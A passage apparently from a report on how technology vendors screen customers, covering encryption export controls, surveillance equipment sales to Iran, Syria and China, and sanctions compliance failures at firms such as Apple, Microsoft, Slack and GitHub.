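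### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that products with 56-bit keys be easy to export. The Clinton administration did not adopt this advice directly. It wanted *key recovery*, in which someone keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain. At the end of 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery.

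Forty companies submitted plans for it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)* also reports that, of 1,488 licence applications in the first nine months, the bureau approved 1,075, worth $3.3 billion, and rejected 20, worth $1.1 million. It returned 97 without a decision, and the rest were still pending. So officials turned away very few of the customers they reviewed. The rules had most of their effect earlier, when companies decided what to build and which sales justified an application.

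In September 1998 the administration made 56-bit products easier to export, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had shown how cheaply a 56-bit key could be broken. It also allowed exports of encryption of any strength to insurers, health organisations, online merchants and foreign subsidiaries of American companies, mostly in about 45 approved countries. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, military agencies and biochemical and pharmaceutical firms still needed individual licences. This was closer to customer screening, because the government was sorting foreign buyers by line of business instead of weakening the product for all of them.

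A year later Vice President Gore announced that export rules would largely stop depending on key length, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Netscape soon offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*.

Software companies had objected to the export rules mainly because of foreign competition. In *Prepared Statement of Roberta Katz*, Katz (1997) told Congress for Netscape that Stronghold in Britain, Siemens Nixdorf in Germany and others were already selling 128-bit products, and that Stronghold and Siemens advertised the limits on their American rivals. She added that small firms could not afford to seek a licence for each foreign customer, and that Netscape would go through four or five versions of its software during the two-year trial of key recovery. American Banker's *Why Banks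 Should Care About the Crypto Wars Erupting in Washington* reported that Sun Microsystems, to compete, announced in May 1997 that it would resell a Moscow company's 128-bit software worldwide without asking the Commerce Department.

The government replied that a 1995 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found the claims about foreign products inaccurate. American software dominated the market and was generally better. President Clinton also ordered that the usual legal provisions on foreign availability not apply to encryption, because discussing the facts in public could expose secrets. Exporters therefore could not use the availability of foreign products as an argument in a licensing dispute. The government was probably right that few foreigners had switched by 1995, but that was a poor guide to the future, since a customer could download a foreign product as easily as an American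 one.

Lawsuits added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption algorithm as a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that source code was speech and that requiring a licence to publish it online violated the First Amendment. He won in a federal trial court and then before an appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government argued that the new regulations made the case moot. Diffie and Landau think officials were delighted to avoid a Supreme Court ruling. In April 2000 a different appeals court held in Junger's lawsuit that source code is protected speech, but the government had already lifted the main restrictions.

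When Gore made the announcement, a bill to loosen the controls had passed all five congressional committees that had to consider it and was heading for a vote. By changing the regulations itself, the administration kept the power to change them again. The growth of online shopping and banking had also given far more voters and companies a stake in strong encryption, and Gore, who was running for president, needed support in Silicon Valley.

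The United States had also hoped that its allies would keep restricting encryption exports. In 1998 it persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger. Then reports about Echelon, an American-led interception network, made many Europeans suspect commercial spying, and their governments came to care more about protecting their communications than restricting encryption. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on exports among members and close partners, and the United States followed with a similar change in July.

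### What survived, and Wind River's fine

Under the 2000 rules, companies still had to submit a product for a one-time technical review, though they could generally ship it if they heard nothing for 30 days. They also had to report some exports afterwards, and people who posted open-source encryption online had to notify the government.

The rules also kept some limits on who could buy. Companies could sell widely sold "retail" products to almost anyone. They could sell many other products, such as equipment that protected a telephone network, freely to private buyers but needed a licence to sell them to foreign governments. Diffie and Landau note that this distinction caused constant friction, because many telephone companies were partly state-owned. The products still controlled were the ones that mattered most to the NSA, whose main targets were national communication systems.

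Wind River Systems, a Californian subsidiary of the chipmaker Intel, got this distinction wrong. It sold operating software that contained encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Wind River Systems, Inc* (2014) alleges 55 unlicensed exports between 2008 and 2011. Fifty-one of them, worth just under $3 million, went to government users in China, Hong Kong, Russia, Israel, South Africa and South Korea. The other four, worth less than $28,000, went to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. A check against the list should have caught those four exports. Wind River reported the sales itself in 2012 and settled for $750,000 without admitting or denying the charges.

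The fine was about a quarter of the value of the sales. The legal maximum was at least $250,000 for each violation, or $13.75 million in total, and the bureau said it had reduced the penalty considerably because Wind River had come forward. The law firm Goodwin's *Software companies now on notice that encryption exports may be treated more* (2014) called the fine a sharp departure from past practice. Goodwin believed it was the first for unlicensed encryption exports that did not also involve a country under a full embargo, such as Iran. In its *Intel Subsidiary Agrees to $750,000 Penalty for Unauthorized Encryption Exports* (2014), the bureau told companies to know their customers and to check that each was eligible for the exemption they were using, which meant that software companies still had to find out which customers were governments, fourteen years after the liberalisation.

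### FREAK and Logjam

The weak products outlasted the rules that required them. Web servers in the 1990s needed an export-grade mode to communicate with foreign browsers. After 2000 hardly anyone needed this mode, but many operators never switched it off.

In March 2015, researchers led by a team at the French institute INRIA disclosed an attack called FREAK. It exploited another old export limit, a 512-bit cap on the numbers that a browser and a server use to agree on a secret key. 512 bits was weak because an attacker can break this kind of encryption by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every possible value.

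The attacker first had to get between a browser and a website, for example on a public wireless network. When the browser asked for normal encryption, the attacker changed the request to ask for the export-grade kind. The server sent back a 512-bit key. Because of a bug, several major browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted this key although they had not asked for it. The attacker could factor the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers kept using the same weak key, so the attacker could then read or alter later connections too. More than a third of websites with valid certificates were initially vulnerable. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website.

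Logjam, which an overlapping team disclosed that May, used a flaw in the protocol itself, rather than a browser bug, to force connections down to another 512-bit export mode. Most of the vulnerable servers shared a single standard number, so the researchers could do a week of calculation once and then break individual connections in about a minute. This let them attack roughly 7 percent of the million most popular websites. Most of the people at risk in 2015 were not the foreigners the rules had targeted, and many were Americans.

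### What the delay was worth

Despite these drawbacks, the security agencies could point to many years of readable messages as a benefit of the controls. In its report on the controls, the Bureau of Export Administration argued that the spread of encryption would make it harder for the government to obtain information vital to national security, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their plans. The controls helped officials even if some smugglers found PGP, as long as most of the people they wanted to listen to used weak encryption or none. Encrypted messages also attract attention when encryption is rare.

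Even opponents of the controls concede much of this. Diffie and Landau write that the United States used export rules for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption, and that the policy succeeded for forty of them. Delaying encryption did little harm while few civilians needed it. The harm grew much larger in the mid-1990s, when the same weak keys began to protect credit cards and company secrets. Outsiders cannot say exactly when the harm overtook the benefits, because what the agencies learned is still mostly secret.

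American intelligence also covertly supplied foreigners with weak encryption. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries over several decades. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. Crypto AG sold secure machines to some friendly governments and rigged ones to most other customers, including Iran and several Latin American military regimes, so that the agencies could read their messages.

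Buyers of an export-grade browser could find out that its encryption was weak and look for a stronger product, but Crypto AG's customers thought they already had strong encryption and used it for their most sensitive messages. The Soviet Union and China, the most important targets, suspected the company's ties to the West and never bought from it.

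## Telecom and network equipment in Iran, Syria, China and Ukraine

Companies that sell telephone or internet equipment often sell to governments, as Crypto AG did. In many countries the state owns the main telephone company, and private operators need a state licence. The licence often requires *lawful interception*, a built-in means for the police to listen to calls.

Western governments helped make wiretapping a standard function of telecom equipment. Index on Censorship, a free-speech organisation, says Nokia, Cisco and other manufacturers built it into their equipment to comply with CALEA, an American law, and similar laws elsewhere. Phone companies in America and Europe now include it routinely. Index on Censorship adds that American policymakers paid little attention to the consequences in other countries.

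An operator in Tehran therefore gives the same reason for ordering interception equipment as an operator in Munich, and both are telling the truth. Iran and Germany differ in whom the police may listen to and whether a judge can stop them, but a salesperson cannot learn this from an order form. A vendor that refuses to supply interception equipment may also have to give up selling the network, which would leave ordinary people with fewer telephones.

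Internet filters pose a similar problem, because a government can block opposition news across a country with the same product a company might use to keep its staff off gambling sites.

### Nokia Siemens Networks in Iran

In the second half of 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture between Finland's Nokia and Germany's Siemens, helped expand Iran's mobile network. It supplied roughly a third of the capacity of two large operators, MCI and Irancell, according to DW's *Technology sales* (2010). Both operators got an interception function, and MCI also got a *monitoring centre*.

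An interception function lets a network copy the calls of a particular number and send them to the authorities. The company called this "passive" because somebody has to tell the network what to intercept and where to send it, usually with a police warrant. The monitoring centre is the equipment that receives the intercepted calls. An operator needs the interception function to get its licence, but a monitoring centre mainly serves the police.

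In June 2009 the Iranian authorities cracked down on protests against the disputed re-election of President Ahmadinejad. News reports then linked Nokia Siemens Networks to the surveillance of protesters. The company replied on 22 June, in *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran* (2009), that its monitoring centre could monitor only local voice calls and could not filter or inspect internet traffic. According to Access Now, a digital-rights group, the company later clarified that the police could also intercept text messages.

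The European Parliament's *Resolution on Iran* (2010) criticised Nokia Siemens for supplying censorship and surveillance technology, and called for a ban on exporting surveillance technology to governments like Iran's. In June 2010 a European Commission official told a parliamentary hearing that he opposed legal restrictions and preferred voluntary agreements, according to EUobserver's *EU company admits blame for sale of phone-snooping gadgets to Iran* (2010).

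By then Nokia Siemens had left the monitoring-centre business, a process it began before the scandal. On 31 March 2009, more than two months before the election, it completed the sale of the division to an investment firm, Perusa, which renamed it Trovicor. Nokia Siemens said at the time that the division's customers were mostly not telephone companies, so the division was not part of its core business. After the crackdown, Nokia Siemens also stopped its remaining work on monitoring centres in Iran and said that it would not provide them to any country. The sale protected Nokia Siemens from further scandals of this kind, but did little to limit which governments could buy a monitoring centre.

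In the *Statement to the European Parliament Public Hearing on New Information Technologies*, Barry French, Nokia Siemens Networks' head of marketing and corporate affairs, said that the company should have understood the issues in Iran better in advance. In Free Speech Debate's *Nokia-Siemens*, company spokesman Ben Roome said that telecom vendors had not usually judged how states might use what they required. He said that the company now vetted all its sales to governments. Asked whether it sold to Syria, Bahrain or Yemen, he said he would need to check.

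An Iranian journalist, Isa Saharkhiz, and his son sued the company in an American court in August 2010. Their lawyer said that the police had located and arrested Saharkhiz as soon as he used his mobile phone while in hiding. The lawyer accepted that every network needs lawful interception, but argued that Iran was using the same device for unlawful interception and that the company knew or should have known it would. The company answered that the family should be suing the Iranian government, and that the United States had no connection with the matter.

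Nokia has since turned the distinction between interception and monitoring centres into a rule. Under its human rights policy (Nokia, 2025), it will sell passive interception that meets international standards to customers who are legally obliged to have it, but not equipment for storing or analysing what they intercept. Staff must also review the country, the type of customer and the intended use before a sale, and senior managers decide the riskier cases.

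Nokia's *Human Rights* page gives five anonymous examples of these reviews. Three concern sales, all of which went ahead. In one, reviewers cleared the sale of standard mobile equipment to an operator in an "extreme-risk" country after an initial screening, because the customer had asked for no unusual surveillance features. In another, a government in an extreme-risk country wanted a private network with an enhanced surveillance feature. Nokia approved the sale on condition that the customer kept to the agreed scope and that any material change would reopen the review. In one of the other two examples, Nokia redesigned a product to remove a sensitive capability from the standard version. This makes screening easier because a customer who wants the capability has to ask for it.

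The policy would probably have stopped the sale of the monitoring centre to Iran in 2008, but not necessarily the sale of the interception function, which the police also needed to eavesdrop on protesters.

### Blue Coat's filters in Syria

Nokia Siemens knew that it was selling to Iran, but Blue Coat Systems, a Californian maker of internet filters, mistakenly thought that it was selling to Iraq.

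Syria had been under a strict American trade embargo since 2004. In August 2011, during the Syrian uprising, an activist group called Telecomix found that the country's internet providers were using Blue Coat devices, and it later released the devices' records. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that over about two weeks that summer, the devices handled more than 750 million requests and blocked about 6 percent of them. They blocked or recorded at least 26,700 attempts to reach opposition websites or sites covering the uprising.

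Blue Coat first said it did not sell to Syria, but in late October it admitted that at least 13 of its devices were there. They came from a shipment of 14 that it had sent to a distributor in Dubai, supposedly for an Iraqi ministry.

The distributor was Computerlinks FZCO. Its contract with Blue Coat required it to obey American export rules and to name the end user in every order. The orders did name end users, but all of them were false:

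| Date of order | Devices | End user given to Blue Coat |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2010 | 8 | Iraq's telecommunications ministry |
| 31 December 2010 | 6 | Iraq's telecommunications ministry |
| 15 May 2011 | 5 | Liwalnet, an internet provider in Afghanistan |
| 5 June 2011 | 3 | Turkish Marine Services, a company in Turkey |

The US government charged Computerlinks over the first three orders, worth about $1.4 million. The firm's staff knew that the devices were going to Syria, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Computerlinks FZCO* (2013). Emails and shipping documents mentioned Syria, and a payment came from there. In April 2011 the firm provided support meant to help the Syrian customer monitor individuals and stop them from getting around the censorship. The firm could not plead ignorance of the law either, because two of its managers had met a US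 export officer in November 2009 to discuss compliance.

Computerlinks paid $2.8 million, twice the value of the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) described this as the statutory maximum. The company also had to hire outside auditors for three reviews of its export compliance.

The people who placed the orders were punished more lightly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Aiman Ammar, Rashid Albuni, Engineering Construction & Contracting Co* describes how two businessmen bought the devices through a regional reseller, which ordered them from Computerlinks. The order fined the businessmen and their companies $7 million, but they had to pay only $250,000 if they committed no further violations for two years. It also barred them from dealing in American exports.

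Blue Coat had better contract terms than Polaroid seems to have had with its South African distributor, but it too relied on the word of a firm that profited from lying. Blue Coat had one clue before the first shipment, which was that the contact address for the Iraqi ministry was Albuni's personal email address. A clerk who noticed this and telephoned the ministry might have stopped the scheme.

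After a sale, Blue Coat also had evidence of where its devices were, because they automatically sent the company status messages over the internet. The address such a message comes from normally shows the sender's country, but Blue Coat said it did not monitor where the messages originated. People familiar with the company told the Journal that its export checks focused on buyers before a sale.

Blue Coat could easily have checked those addresses against a list of Syrian ones. Google was already blocking some of its software in embargoed countries this way. Even outsiders without access to Blue Coat's servers were able to find devices in Syria. In *Behind Blue Coat*, research for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Dalek and Senft (2011) scanned addresses belonging to Syria's state telephone company from abroad and found four devices that Telecomix had not listed. They also found a Syrian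 monitoring page showing that Blue Coat devices had been in use since at least April 2011.

That was before the May and June orders. If Blue Coat had looked at the messages that spring, it would have had good reason to question eight more devices bound for the same distributor. The check would have come too late for the first shipments, and a careful smuggler could have hidden the devices' location by blocking the messages or routing them through another country. But the Syrians seem to have made no such effort until the scandal broke. In mid-October, somebody renamed several devices on the monitoring page from "BlueCoat" to "Blue" or "Bue".

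Blue Coat said it could not remotely switch off devices that were already in place, though it cancelled their support contracts. This surprised Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US company admits its technology has been used by Syrian government* (2011), he argued that most authoritarian governments could keep up with the changing web only through continuous support from Western vendors. Blue Coat replied in effect that the Syrian devices were not getting that support, because they had no access to its main database of websites.

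The Citizen Lab researchers tested this in July 2012. They set up new websites offering ways around censorship and submitted some of them to Blue Coat, which classified them correctly within a day. Five days later users in Syria could still reach those sites, so the Syrian filters had apparently not received the update. The test was not conclusive, since the network used in the test might not have blocked that category.

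In May 2013 Telecomix reported 34 more Blue Coat devices in Syria, which it believed had been installed recently. Blue Coat told Coker and Valentino-Devries (2013) that it was now blocking Syrian addresses from its servers, including the servers that supplied updates. A filter without updates still blocks the sites on its old list but misses new ones. Withholding updates therefore works rather like the limits on spare parts for computers sold to the Soviet Union, because the product gradually becomes less useful.

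Blue Coat screened its customers only to comply with the embargo. It had no policy against selling to governments that censored the internet, and its devices blocked websites in Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Steve Daheb, a senior vice-president, said it was up to the US government to decide whom American companies should not deal with.

### Cisco and the line between standard and customised products

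Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, faced the more serious accusation that it had knowingly adapted its technology for persecution. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued the company in California. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al.* (2026), they said that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that allowed the Chinese government to identify and apprehend them.

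Cisco denied customising its products for repression and said it sold China the same equipment as everyone else. Some of its own documents make this harder to believe. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) describes papers leaked in 2008 in which Cisco treated the Golden Shield, China's internet censorship project, as a sales opportunity and quoted a Chinese official who called Falun Gong an "evil cult". A Cisco presentation from the same year said Cisco's products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web, and other presentations called this material a "threat".

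The documents are strong evidence that Cisco's sales staff knew what the customer wanted, but weaker evidence of what its engineers built. A standard filter can search for any word its owner enters, and a salesperson might well promise a customer more than the product can do. To establish what Cisco built, a court would have needed to examine the designs and hear from the people who installed the equipment.

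A seller's liability for a customer's crime usually depends on what the seller knew, what it intended and how much it helped, and customising a product is evidence on all three points. A company that writes software to recognise one religious group's material has to know whom the customer is looking for, and the customer may have no other supplier. By contrast, a company that sells the same router to thousands of customers may know nothing about any one of them, and a buyer it refuses can often get a similar router elsewhere.

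American courts have been reluctant to punish sellers of standard products. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group use services that were open to almost anyone. Sellers that customised their products were not always held liable either, and IBM won the apartheid lawsuit. The appeals court for the western states was more receptive to such suits than the New York court in the IBM case, and in 2023 it let the case against Cisco proceed.

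The Supreme Court ended the case on 23 June 2026 without deciding what Cisco had built. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026) reports that Cisco's lawyers had argued that the Alien Tort Statute covered only the few wrongs Congress had in mind when it passed the law, such as piracy and attacks on ambassadors, and that Congress had never authorised suits for aiding and abetting. The court held that victims could not sue anyone for aiding and abetting under that statute or under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which one plaintiff had used against two Cisco executives.

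The court also went further than dismissing the case required. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) explains that courts may no longer recognise new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute. In 2004 the court had suggested that some human rights claims might be allowed, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett now wrote for the majority that "this class is a null set". Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling shut out virtually every future victim who wanted to sue under the statute.

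Under these two laws, it no longer matters whether a vendor customised its product, because victims cannot sue it for helping in either case. *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, criticises the decision for preventing any effective examination of the claims against Cisco. Whether a product is customised still matters inside companies, and Nokia's reviewers, for instance, use this distinction to decide which orders need a closer look.

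Blue Coat's filters were standard products, but the support that Computerlinks gave in April 2011 helped a particular customer with its censorship. A vendor that looks only at the hardware would miss this. Its support engineers are often better placed than its salespeople to learn what a customer is doing, because they hear which problems the customer wants to solve.

### Sandvine's eight months on the Entity List

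The Supreme Court's majority suggested that "the political branches" might provide redress instead. The Commerce Department had already shown one way to do this in February 2024, when it put Sandvine, a Canadian company that makes equipment for managing internet traffic, on the Entity List. The Egyptian government had used Sandvine's products to censor news and human rights activists' speech online, according to Law360's *Implementing Human Rights Due Diligence*.

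The department used the list, which normally restricts dangerous buyers, against a seller because of what its customers had done. American companies now needed a licence to supply Sandvine with parts, software or other goods covered by the export rules. The listing covered Sandvine in Canada, India, Japan, Malaysia, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, so the company could not avoid the restriction by ordering through an office in one of those countries.

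The listing worked quickly. On 21 October 2024 the Commerce Department took Sandvine off the Entity List, citing changes to its governance and business practices (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*, 2024). The company had agreed to sell only in democratic countries. It had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more. Sandvine also announced new owners and new leaders (Sandvine, 2024), and it later changed its name to AppLogic Networks.

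Selling only to democracies is a crude form of customer screening. Sandvine no longer has to judge whether a particular Egyptian ministry will misuse a product, which it was badly placed to do, and salespeople can't argue that a customer is an exception. But internet providers in the excluded countries also lose a supplier of ordinary traffic-management tools, and an elected government can still spy on its critics. Equipment already installed may also keep working after the vendor leaves, as Blue Coat's did.

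Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the reforms as a sign that targeted sanctions can change a company's behaviour, but warned the government against removing companies from the list too early. The warning was reasonable, because the department gave up its leverage while Sandvine was still leaving some of the countries. But a company has less reason to reform if it expects to stay on the list whatever it does.

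### Starlink's approved terminals in Ukraine

SpaceX had far more control over its product than these other vendors had over theirs. Its Starlink service provides internet access by satellite, and a terminal is useless if the company refuses to connect it. Ukraine's army has depended on Starlink since 2022. SpaceX did not sell to Russia, but Russian troops used Starlink too, with terminals obtained through intermediaries.

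SpaceX could tell where a terminal was, but along a moving front line this did not reveal which army was using it. If the company cut off a whole area, Ukrainian soldiers there would lose their connection too. SpaceX had no good way to find out by itself who held each terminal.

In early February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX responded with an allowlist. Users in Ukraine had to register their terminals with the authorities, and SpaceX disconnected any not on the list. Ukrainian officials said that this had cut off Russian forces, and Russian military bloggers complained of lost connections. The complaints are the better evidence, since the bloggers had little reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success. Neither side's reports reliably show how much the lost connections affected the fighting.

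The arrangement was a sensible division of work because the Ukrainian government could find out which terminals belonged to its soldiers, hospitals and businesses, and SpaceX could disconnect the rest without anyone having to trace how a Russian unit had got its terminal. However, legitimate users who had not yet registered lost service, and a Russian unit could still try to get someone in Ukraine to register a terminal for it.

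### Which official checks would have caught these cases

In September 2020 the State Department published voluntary guidance for American companies whose products could help foreign governments carry out surveillance. It drew on the United Nations' principles for business and human rights. The department advised a seller to:

- work out how a government could misuse the product;
- examine the human rights record of the agency that would use it;
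- check whether the country's surveillance laws and practices respected human rights;
- look into everyone involved in the sale, including distributors and resellers;
- reduce the remaining risks by limiting the product's features and setting contract terms;
- keep watching for misuse after the sale, and provide a way for people to complain.

Most of the sales described here took place before 2020, and Nokia Siemens and Sandvine were not American, so this section evaluates the checks themselves, not whether the companies followed them.

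| Case | Most useful check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia Siemens in Iran | The government's record and laws | A warning about the monitoring centre |
| Blue Coat in Syria | Resellers, then use after the sale | A chance to stop the first order and a good chance to stop the later ones |
| Cisco in China | Possible misuse and the agency's record | A clear warning, if the allegations are true |
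| Sandvine in Egypt | The government's record, then use after the sale | A warning before the sale, and grounds to end support later |
| Starlink in Ukraine | Use after the sale | Signs of misuse, but no way to identify the users without Ukraine's help |

The checks on a government's record would have worked best in Iran, where the vendor knew its customer and the customer's reputation was well known. They would have been nearly useless to Blue Coat, which would have carefully studied Iraq without learning who the real buyer was. EFF (2013) concluded that sellers have to identify the final purchaser, however many middlemen there are. Financier Worldwide's *Integrating human rights assessments into your company's sales compliance protocols* suggests that companies could start with the corruption checks many already run on their resellers, and look at the resellers' dealings in repressive countries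 at the same time.

Even asking who will use the equipment may not be enough if the reseller lies. The Syrian buyers deceived another American manufacturer, Brocade, in the same period. Brocade asked who would use its network equipment before it approved an order in April 2011, and the buyers gave another false name, this time a company in Egypt. Brocade would have had to contact that company directly to discover the lie.

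Cisco's case shows a different limit of voluntary guidance. If the allegations are true, its staff already knew who the customer was and what it wanted, because they had described both in their sales presentations, so they would have learned nothing new from another questionnaire. Someone senior would have had to turn down the sale, and under the guidance nobody outside the company could make them do so.

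## How cloud and online software firms refuse customers

Cloud providers, app stores and online software services can cut off a customer at any time, as SpaceX did in Ukraine, whereas Cisco could turn down a Chinese order only before it shipped the equipment. Online firms mostly do this automatically, using software that checks millions of accounts against sanctions lists and embargoed countries and closes or restricts those that match. Far less often, managers cut off a customer because of what it did with the service.

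### How sanctioned customers got through

Sanctions law imposes strict liability, so large firms try to check all their accounts. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has reached settlements with Apple, Amazon and Microsoft that show in unusual detail how these checks fail.

SIS, a Slovenian software firm, sold apps through Apple's App Store. On 24 February 2015 OFAC put SIS and its majority owner on its sanctions list as drug traffickers. Apple checked its app developers against the new entries the same day but missed the firm. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple's records had the name as "SIS DOO" and the list had it as "SIS d.o.o.", and Apple's software did not match the two. ("D.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".) The address in Apple's records did match the one OFAC had published, and the owner's full name was on the account. But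 Apple screened only people described as "developers", and the account described the owner as an "administrator".

SIS then transferred its apps to two other companies. One was formed a few days after the listing. The owner of the other took over SIS's account and entered new bank details. No Apple employee reviewed either transfer. Apple finally identified SIS in February 2017, after improving its software, but it kept paying one of the two companies for several more months.

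Amazon's case mostly involved cheap retail orders, so it is better evidence about address checks than about cloud accounts. OFAC (2020) gives the example of an address in "Yalta, Krimea". Yalta is a city in Crimea, which was under an American embargo, but Amazon's software flagged neither the city nor the alternative spelling of the region. It also let through orders for Iranian embassies in other countries. In several hundred cases, it missed correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the sanctions list.

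Microsoft's failures were more serious. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, most of them involving sanctioned Russian companies or people in Crimea. Microsoft sold much of its software in bulk through resellers, and some of them did not give it full information about the final customer. Even when Microsoft had a name, its screening had several gaps:

- It did not search for the Cyrillic or Chinese versions of listed names, although many customers in Russia and China wrote their names that way.
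- It missed companies that were not on the list themselves but belonged mostly to someone who was.
- It kept names, addresses and tax numbers in separate databases and did not combine them.
- It was sometimes slow to recheck existing customers when OFAC added names to the list.

Some of Microsoft's own employees also worked around the checks. After Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian oil and gas company, staff at Microsoft's Russian office arranged the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym. IBM's Moscow subsidiary deceived its headquarters in much the same way in 1996. Better matching software would have helped little in either case, because the people entering the customer's details wanted the check to miss the customer.

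But when Microsoft discovered the sales, it cancelled the licence keys, which IBM could not have done. Customers had to activate their software through Microsoft's servers, so the sanctioned firms could no longer activate its programs.

| Settlement | Value of the business | Penalty | Legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2019 | $1,152,868 | $466,912 | $74.3 million |
| Amazon, 2020 | About $269,000 | $134,523 | $1.04 billion |
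| Microsoft, 2023 | $12.1 million | $2,980,265.86 | $404.6 million |

Microsoft also settled related export charges with the Commerce Department for $624,013, less a credit of $276,382 for what it was paying OFAC.

The penalties were small because all three companies had reported themselves and OFAC did not consider the cases egregious. In such cases, OFAC starts from half the value of the transactions when it sets a penalty. Computerlinks, which knew it was supplying Syria, paid twice the value. The lower starting point seems a sensible way to treat honest mistakes, since a company that expected the maximum penalty would have little reason to look for them. Microsoft's review of past sales took more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers and may well have cost it more than the settlement.

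### Accounts closed by mistake

All three companies responded by searching more widely. Apple, for example, changed its software to allow for differences in spelling and capital letters, and began screening the people and banks that received its payments. A wider search catches more sanctioned customers, but also more innocent people who resemble them.

Suppose an online service has 50 million accounts, of which 100 belong to sanctioned people. Its software finds 95 of the 100 and flags one innocent account in a thousand. Even at that low error rate, it produces about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 530 is correct. If the company closes every flagged account without further review, nearly everyone it shuts out will be innocent.

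On 19 December 2018, the workplace messaging company Slack updated the system it used to comply with embargoes and closed a number of accounts that it believed were connected with sanctioned countries. Users in Canada and Belgium complained, and some said they had only visited Iran. A doctoral student in Canada, quoted by 9to5Mac, had no teammates in Iran and asked whether Slack was closing accounts because of ethnicity.

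Slack denied this and said it had no information about users' ethnicity or nationality. It had worked out their locations mainly from their IP addresses, and its system had treated some old logins as evidence of where people lived. A student who had checked messages while visiting grandparents in Tehran could look like a resident of Iran.

Slack admitted in *An apology and an update* (2018) that it had made a series of mistakes, and offered to review any account closure that a user disputed. It restored most of the accounts within two days but would not tell the Associated Press how many people it had affected (*Slack*, 2018). It also apologised to the users it had meant to remove for how it had handled their removal.

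Slack then switched to blocking anyone who connected from an embargoed country while leaving the account open, so that a traveller could use it again after going home. This fits the evidence much better, because Slack acts only on the user's current location. It is easier to evade, since a person in Iran can route the connection through another country, but an honest user blocked by mistake loses a few days of access instead of an account.

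GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, tried to restrict users no more than the law required. In July 2019 it blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other sanctioned places from some of its services. GeekWire's *Microsoft-owned GitHub restricts accounts in countries facing U.S. sanctions* reports that the chief executive, Nat Friedman, called it painful to hear how the restrictions had hurt people. Those developers lost access to their private projects but could still work on public ones, and each restricted account displayed a link to an appeal form, according to GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019).

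The restrictions were still harsh for anyone with private work on the site. Friedman said that GitHub did not believe the law let it warn people in advance. GitHub also read the law as barring users from downloading their private code afterwards. Users could regain access to a private project by making it public, but GitHub warns that this cannot be undone. A freelancer in Tehran writing a program for a client could therefore either lose the code or publish it.

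GitHub then asked OFAC for permission to serve Iran in full. GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced in January 2021 that it had a licence covering individuals and organisations, private and public projects, and free and paid accounts. Getting the licence took two years of costly legal and technical work, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021). The centre considered the licence important because the withdrawal of secure online services had particularly hurt Iranian activists and dissidents, who most need them. A small company would probably have found it cheaper to keep refusing Iranians. GitHub later lifted its restrictions on Syria too, after the United States changed its rules.

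*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure the effect on 5,743 users who gave Iran as their location. About 34 percent stopped contributing during the restrictions, and 96 percent of those returned afterwards. That return rate is heavily overstated, because the researchers had already excluded everyone who made no contributions in 2022, which would have removed most of the people who left for good. The researchers also count 3,748 users as having found a way to continue despite the sanctions, but many of them may not have needed a workaround, since public projects had stayed open.

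### Nayara Energy

The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 18 July 2025 because Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owned just over 49 percent of it. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, which led to a dispute. Microsoft had identified the company correctly, but neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Rosneft's stake was also slightly too small to meet the 50 percent test that American officials apply to subsidiaries of sanctioned firms.

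Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice or consultation. Microsoft restored the services within days, by about 30 July. Microsoft had some reason for caution, because its large European subsidiaries must obey EU sanctions. But it had applied an EU list to a customer in India, and its quick reversal suggests that it could have kept the service running while its lawyers examined the question.

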